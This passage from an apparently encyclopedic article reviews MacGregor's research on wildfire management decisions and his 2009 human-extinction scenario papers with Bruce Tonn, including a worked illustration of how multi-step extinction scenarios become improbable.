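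The researchers chose the two fires as demonstrations, largely because the records and staff were easy to reach, and did not judge whether anyone had decided well. In a follow-up, *Decision modeling for fire incident analysis*, MacGregor and González-Cabán (2009) again applied the approach to two fires and stressed the same themes, including local knowledge and worst-case planning. This work did not test whether reviews done this way prevent later mistakes.

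### Risks to the person in charge

For the next project, MacGregor and González-Cabán (2013) suggested in *Managing the risks of risk management on large fires* that fire managers also face risks to themselves, such as legal liability or damage to their image as leaders. Fire reviews tend to leave out these risks. They proposed to interview managers of fires in California, Oregon and Washington that had each cost more than $5 million. The paper's abstract describes the plan and reports no measurements.

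González-Cabán and MacGregor published the results in *Perception and management of sociopolitical risks on large fires* (2019), MacGregor's latest known publication. They had presented a shorter version in 2016. They had lowered the threshold to $2 million, which gave them 74 fires from 2009 to 2013 and 173 sets of answers. The table shows what respondents said had been done on a particular fire because of political or social pressure.

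| | More | Less | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness of strategy | 7.5% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Aggressiveness of tactics | 17.3% | 0% | 67.6% |
| Ground resources | 3.5% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Aircraft and other aviation resources | 15.0% | 0% | 54.3% |

The remaining respondents did not know or did not answer. Most managers saw no effect from pressure, which counts against the idea that it routinely drives decisions on large fires. When managers did see an effect, it was always to fight the fire harder. The true effect could be larger, because the managers were reporting on a sensitive subject and González-Cabán and MacGregor did not compare their accounts with records of what crews and aircraft did.

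They also interviewed 39 of the respondents about risks to their careers. All 39 had felt such a risk at some time, but only 15% had felt it on the fire in question. Forty-one percent said they protected themselves by deciding as others had before them. Upper-level managers could recall few cases of anyone losing a job over such a decision, so fear for one's career seems to be much more common than job loss.

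### Is every fire an emergency?

According to Calkin and Thompson (2015), MacGregor described federal fire agencies' knowledge of risk management as "a mile wide and an inch deep" at a 2014 meeting on wildfire risk. He later joined them in writing a broader critique, *Rethinking the Wildland Fire Management System* (Thompson, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018). Three of its five authors worked for the Forest Service, which means much of the criticism came from inside the agency.

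Thompson and colleagues argue that treating every fire as an emergency makes managers assume that time is short, lives are at risk and action is better than analysis. Managers then send in crews by default, and may keep spending on an effort that cannot succeed. In forests that evolved with frequent fire, putting out mild fires also lets fuel build up for a worse one later. Where no community is in danger or crews have little chance of success, Thompson and colleagues would have managers start by not intervening and justify each increase in the response.

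They also object to an often-quoted figure, that the first attack on fires on federal land succeeds 95–98% of the time. Some of those fires would have gone out by themselves, though this alone changes the figure little. If crews stop 97 fires out of 100 and 30 would have died out anyway, the crews still stop 67 of the other 70, or about 96%. The stronger objection is that the figure counts every fire as unwanted. Putting out a mild fire that would have cleared fuel from a remote forest counts as a success, and federal records have no category to separate it from a fire threatening a town.

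There is still a strong case for responding quickly. The Fork Fire in MacGregor's work covered two acres when crews arrived and went on to burn more than 80,000. Thompson and colleagues concede that a fast emergency response is "absolutely essential" in some places, especially where fire threatens communities or critical infrastructure. They also accept that calm weather may offer the best chance to contain a fire before conditions get worse. Letting more fires burn could raise costs and smoke exposure in the near term, and some fires could escape and do damage.

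They propose deciding before the fire season where fire would be welcome and where crews could stop it. The Tonto National Forest in Arizona had done this before the 2017 Pinal Fire, and managers used lines they had already mapped to limit its spread. The example is encouraging, but it cannot show how much the planning helped, because there is no similar fire managed in the usual way to compare it with.

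MacGregor's position here seems at odds with his work with Klein, because the 2018 paper recommends basing decisions on planning instead of intuition and questions whether intuition is reliable on wildfires. The two views are compatible if the reliability of intuition depends on the kind of decision. The chief at the tanker fire could see within minutes whether the foam was working. A forest manager who puts out a harmless fire may never learn that doing so made another fire worse twenty years later, and so has little chance to develop good intuitions about that choice.

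Federal policy already gave managers some of this freedom. Since 1995 it has allowed responses other than immediate suppression, and since 2009 managers have been able to fight a natural fire and use it for ecological benefit at the same time. They must still begin by trying to put out fires that people cause. *Factors influencing wildfire management decisions after the 2009 US federal policy update*, a January 2024 paper by Fillmore, McCaffrey and colleagues, reports some evidence that this wider discretion had the opposite of its intended effect and that managers remained cautious about letting fires burn.

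In 2021, Fillmore and colleagues, who included the lead author of the 2018 paper, interviewed 33 people about 15 fires while the fires were still burning. This timing reduces the problem of hindsight in the critical decision method. They found 82 of the 110 influences on decisions that earlier research had identified under the older policy, along with 68 new ones. Earlier studies they review found that managers used the federal decision-support software mostly to document their thinking and less to make the decision. If so, better analysis will not change much unless it reaches managers before they decide.

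## The human extinction papers with Bruce Tonn

In 2009, MacGregor published two papers with Bruce Tonn, a professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, on how humans might go extinct. One is a story that runs to the year 3000.

Public Health Post's short biography *Bruce Tonn* describes Tonn as known for research on the health benefits of making low-income homes more energy-efficient. He does this work as president of Three3, a nonprofit research organization in Knoxville. From 1999 he also wrote regularly about the distant future in *Futures*, an academic journal for futures studies. Researchers in that field imagine and compare several possible futures instead of trying to predict one.

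The earliest known link between the two men is an acknowledgment in *Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad, 2007), which lists MacGregor as one of three named reviewers and gives his address at MacGregor-Bates in Cottage Grove, Oregon. He and Tonn were therefore in touch by 2007, but there is no known account of how they met or who suggested working together.

MacGregor and Tonn published their first joint paper, *Individual approaches to futures thinking and decision making*, in *Futures* earlier in 2009. Its subject was close to MacGregor's earlier work on judgment. *Foresight styles of strategy level leaders* (Van der Laan and Erwee, 2010), a study of 298 senior people in Australian and South African organizations, cites it to support using psychological measures in foresight research.

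### The special issue

The two papers came out in late 2009 in an issue of *Futures* devoted to human extinction. The issue had at least twelve articles, four of which Tonn wrote or co-wrote. He and MacGregor probably edited it, since they wrote the opening article, which editors usually write.

That article, Tonn and MacGregor's *Are we doomed?* (2009), is three pages long. According to an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, it introduces papers on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions, and argues that killing the last humans would be difficult but that an unlikely combination of these risks might do it.

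Human extinction would be difficult to cause. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of them would have left 6.8 million. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. The review adds that people would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

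Several of the other articles explore which events could do this together. In *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events*, Carpenter and Bishop (2009) searched past disasters for the kinds of interaction that human extinction would need. *World on fire* (Morgan, 2009) presents one scenario about nuclear weapons on automated alert and another about runaway climate change. *A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009) summarizes Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man* and relates it to modern futures studies. In *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, Lopes and colleagues (2009) wrote that the practical reason for writing such stories is to learn how to change before a catastrophe happens.

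Tonn alone wrote the issue's survey article, *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009), which reported that 45% of almost 600 web survey respondents believed that humans will become extinct. Many of these expected it within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away. The belief was more common among secular people than among Protestants. It was also more common among people who were older, thought about the future more, could imagine it better, or thought humans had little control over their future.

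The figures match a survey of 572 people that Tonn and Conrad had described earlier, so Tonn was probably using the same data, collected from January to April 2004. Tonn and Conrad had emailed their contacts and some mailing lists and asked people to pass the survey on. Three-quarters of the respondents were from the United States and 44.5% had a postgraduate degree, so the 45% figure is a poor guide to what the public thinks. The question also gave no time frame. Someone who knows that the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in several billion years could answer "yes" without expecting extinction any time soon.

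In the 2004 survey, the median respondent took "the future" to mean ten years from now, and most people's picture of it became much less clear at around ten to twenty years. Readers of a scenario that ends in 3000 have to picture about a thousand years, and a story is one way to help them do that.

### A singular chain of events

Tonn and MacGregor (2009) wrote a scenario about human extinction in *A singular chain of events*. In futures studies, a scenario is a written account of how a possible future could come about, whether or not its writers think it likely. The paper's abstract outlines the story in three blocks of events without naming specific disasters.

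It begins with events that severely reduce the human population within a few years. This is the easiest block to believe because the events do not have to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that over 5 billion people could die in a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mostly from crop failure after smoke blocks sunlight. Another team of modelers expects less soot and a less severe outcome.

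Next, civilization and its technology regress and the population falls further. A small, scattered population cannot run a microchip factory or a vaccine plant, and after a few generations people may forget how. This block matters most to the argument because it removes people's main defense, their ability to understand and respond to a new threat. It could also last for centuries, since the first losses take only a few years and the story may run until 3000.

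Finally, the environment changes across the whole planet in ways the remaining people are not prepared for. The last human being dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000, which suggests that something has happened to the air, though the abstract gives no details. The order of events is important because an advanced society like that of 2009 might survive bad air for a long time in sealed shelters with their own oxygen supply, but people several centuries into a decline might no longer be able to build them.

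The US Department of Energy's record of *A Singular Chain of Events* lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory as the research organization and the department's energy-efficiency office as the sponsor. This surprising sponsorship of a story about the last human being probably came about through Tonn's energy research.

Carpenter and Bishop's *The seventh mass extinction* (2009), another scenario from the same issue, has a similar structure but moves much faster, from 2010 to about 2080. Global warming brings famine, flooding and wars over resources. Terrorism increases, and a series of deadly engineered organisms escapes or is released. Then something strikes the Earth, causing earthquakes, tsunamis, more famine and eventually an ice age.

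In both stories, a series of events weakens humanity before it goes extinct, but some of the events are more closely linked than others. Famine can plausibly lead to war, and war to the use of biological weapons, but neither famine nor war makes an asteroid impact more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometer wide in the coming century. At that rate, the chance of one within a given 70-year period is about 1 in 170,000, not counting the other steps.

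A story with a later end date leaves more time for something rare to happen. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study suggesting that volcanic eruptions as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. The chance of one in a given thousand years would then be between 1 in 60 and 1 in 6,000. But a thousand years also gives survivors a long time to recover. Tonn and MacGregor's story works only if decline continues, or at least if no recovery gets far enough before the air changes.

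Not every writer in the issue thought decline was necessary. Jones (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, imagined the planet settling at a temperature too high for people to survive, while human progress continued almost to the end. That scenario requires fewer separate disasters, but one of them must be much more powerful.

### Testing the chain

The rough calculation below shows how quickly a chain of events becomes unlikely. Its percentages are invented and do not come from Tonn and MacGregor. Each figure in the middle column is the chance of that step if all the earlier steps have happened.

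| Step, by the year 3000 | Invented chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters kill most people within a few years | 10% | 10% |
| Civilization regresses and does not recover | 20% | 2% |
| An environmental change kills everyone who is left | 5% | 0.1% |

None of the three steps is extremely unlikely, but the chance of all three happening is only 1 in 1,000. Adding detail lowers the figure further. If only one in ten such environmental changes would suffocate people, and the rest would starve or freeze them, the chance of the story ending as it does in the paper falls to 1 in 10,000.

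Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, although adding events can't make it more probable. Detail makes the story easier to picture, and each event seems to follow naturally from the last, so the whole can seem more likely than any of its parts. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. MacGregor's work with Slovic on the affect heuristic gives another reason for care, since people who are frightened by a vivid outcome, such as the last person on Earth running out of air, may give little weight to the odds.

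The same calculation supports part of Tonn and MacGregor's case. If the environmental change had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out a healthy, technologically advanced civilization, the roundabout route, at 1 in 1,000, would be ten times as likely as the direct one. A researcher who studied each hazard separately, and asked only whether it could kill everyone in today's world, would miss most of the danger. With other invented numbers the direct route could easily be more likely, so the example shows only that combinations can matter.

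The obvious reply to the calculation is that the low probability of one scenario is no evidence that extinction is unlikely. A scenario is meant to show one possible route to extinction, not how likely that route is, and there may be a great many others. If there were a thousand other routes, each with 1 chance in 100,000 and no two able to happen together, their total risk would be 1%.

This is a good defense of the scenario, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from one. Nobody can list all the routes to extinction and add up their probabilities, and a writer who makes no claim about likelihood cannot tell a government how much to spend on prevention. A scenario is more useful for finding a step that many routes share. In Tonn and MacGregor's story, that step is the failure to recover. Stored food, seeds and technical manuals might help survivors after a nuclear war, a pandemic or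 an asteroid impact, so they are worth having even if nobody knows which disaster is coming.

Whether a low probability of extinction is reassuring also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In another 2009 paper, *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn derived limits on that risk from three duties to future people, one of which was fairness. All of the limits were at or below 10⁻²⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. By that standard, even a very unlikely chain of events is far too risky. Nobody could check whether the standard is met, because no method of estimating extinction risk is nearly that precise. There is no sign that MacGregor shared Tonn's standard.

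### Putting a number on extinction

A few years later, Tonn studied how to estimate the risk of human extinction, this time without MacGregor. In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) pointed out that researchers and commissions had called this risk high, but none of their estimates came from a rigorous method suited to the problem. Tonn and Stiefel compared seven methods on criteria such as effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields.

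The simplest of the seven methods is to ask people for a probability. Others build the estimate from smaller parts. A Bayesian network, for example, links events and specifies how each one changes the chance of the next. Another method, which connects directly to the 2009 issue, gives people particular extinction scenarios as anchors, or starting points, for their probabilities. This could help because "extinction" is vague and people may have different events in mind, but the choice of scenario could also pull their answers up or down. Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining the methods, which makes sense if the methods have different weaknesses, though it would not remove a bias they all share.

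A standard way to estimate a risk is to multiply the probabilities of the events that would lead to it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of how researchers estimate existential risks, describes one researcher who multiplied the probabilities of four events to estimate the risk of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Other researchers estimated the risk that flu experiments would start a pandemic by multiplying the probabilities of only two events, a laboratory infection and a failure of biosecurity. Two sets of researchers applied the same model to the same risk and got estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

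The result is so sensitive because errors multiply, as they do in decomposition. If all three invented percentages in the table were three times too low, the true chance of the full chain would be 2.7% instead of 0.1%. If they were all three times too high, it would be about 1 in 27,000. MacGregor himself advised breaking up an estimate only when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. That condition seems hard to meet for the collapse of civilization, which has never happened on a global scale.

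Current research supports the idea of combined causes more than it supports any particular number. In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any one year, or at most about 1 in 870 over a thousand years. The estimate is based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived. He also cites Baum's caution that it leaves out how natural threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilization. The survival record includes early humans, who did not depend on power grids or global food trade.

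He considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, but thinks disease could plausibly contribute alongside other factors. He says much the same about nuclear war, which would probably not kill everyone but would badly damage the world's ability to deal with other threats. Tonn and MacGregor's story follows similar reasoning. Estimates for engineered diseases vary widely. One pair of researchers calls the chance of such diseases being the main cause of extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. The review also covers the possible loss of control over advanced AI, which could cause extinction without a long chain of separate disasters.

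### How later writers have used the papers

The clearest sign that other researchers noticed the 2009 papers is their inclusion in Baum's *Bibliography* (2011), a list of 115 works on global catastrophes. Baum, a specialist in the subject, compiled it partly because writing on global catastrophes was scattered and people underestimated how much of it existed. He listed both extinction papers and ten more articles from the special issue, but did not comment on the two papers individually.

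Tonn's later work on methods has had a more visible influence. Beard and colleagues discuss his article with Stiefel and endorse most of its recommendations. Tonn also wrote a book, *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2021), about the policies and institutions that could help humanity survive into the very distant future. It includes chapters on existential risks and on twelve "perpetual obligations".

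The idea that several disasters might together cause human extinction, even if none could alone, has become fairly common. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, notes that animal extinctions often have many causes and describes three ways the same could be true of humans. Several pressures could together wear the population down, one event could make another deadly, or extinction could require two events. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario has elements of all three. A writer for Scientific American considers a combination of catastrophes the most likely route to extinction, because humans are hardy.

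Researchers have also continued to write extinction stories. *Extinction scenarios 2075 videos and narratives*, from SERI at Stanford University, includes one in which an explosion linked to a new energy technology ends decades of growth and leads to an extinction event. These resemblances are weak evidence that Tonn and MacGregor influenced later writers. Carpenter and Bishop were already studying combined causes in the same issue, and anyone who asks how a disaster could reach the last few million people is likely to come to a similar answer.
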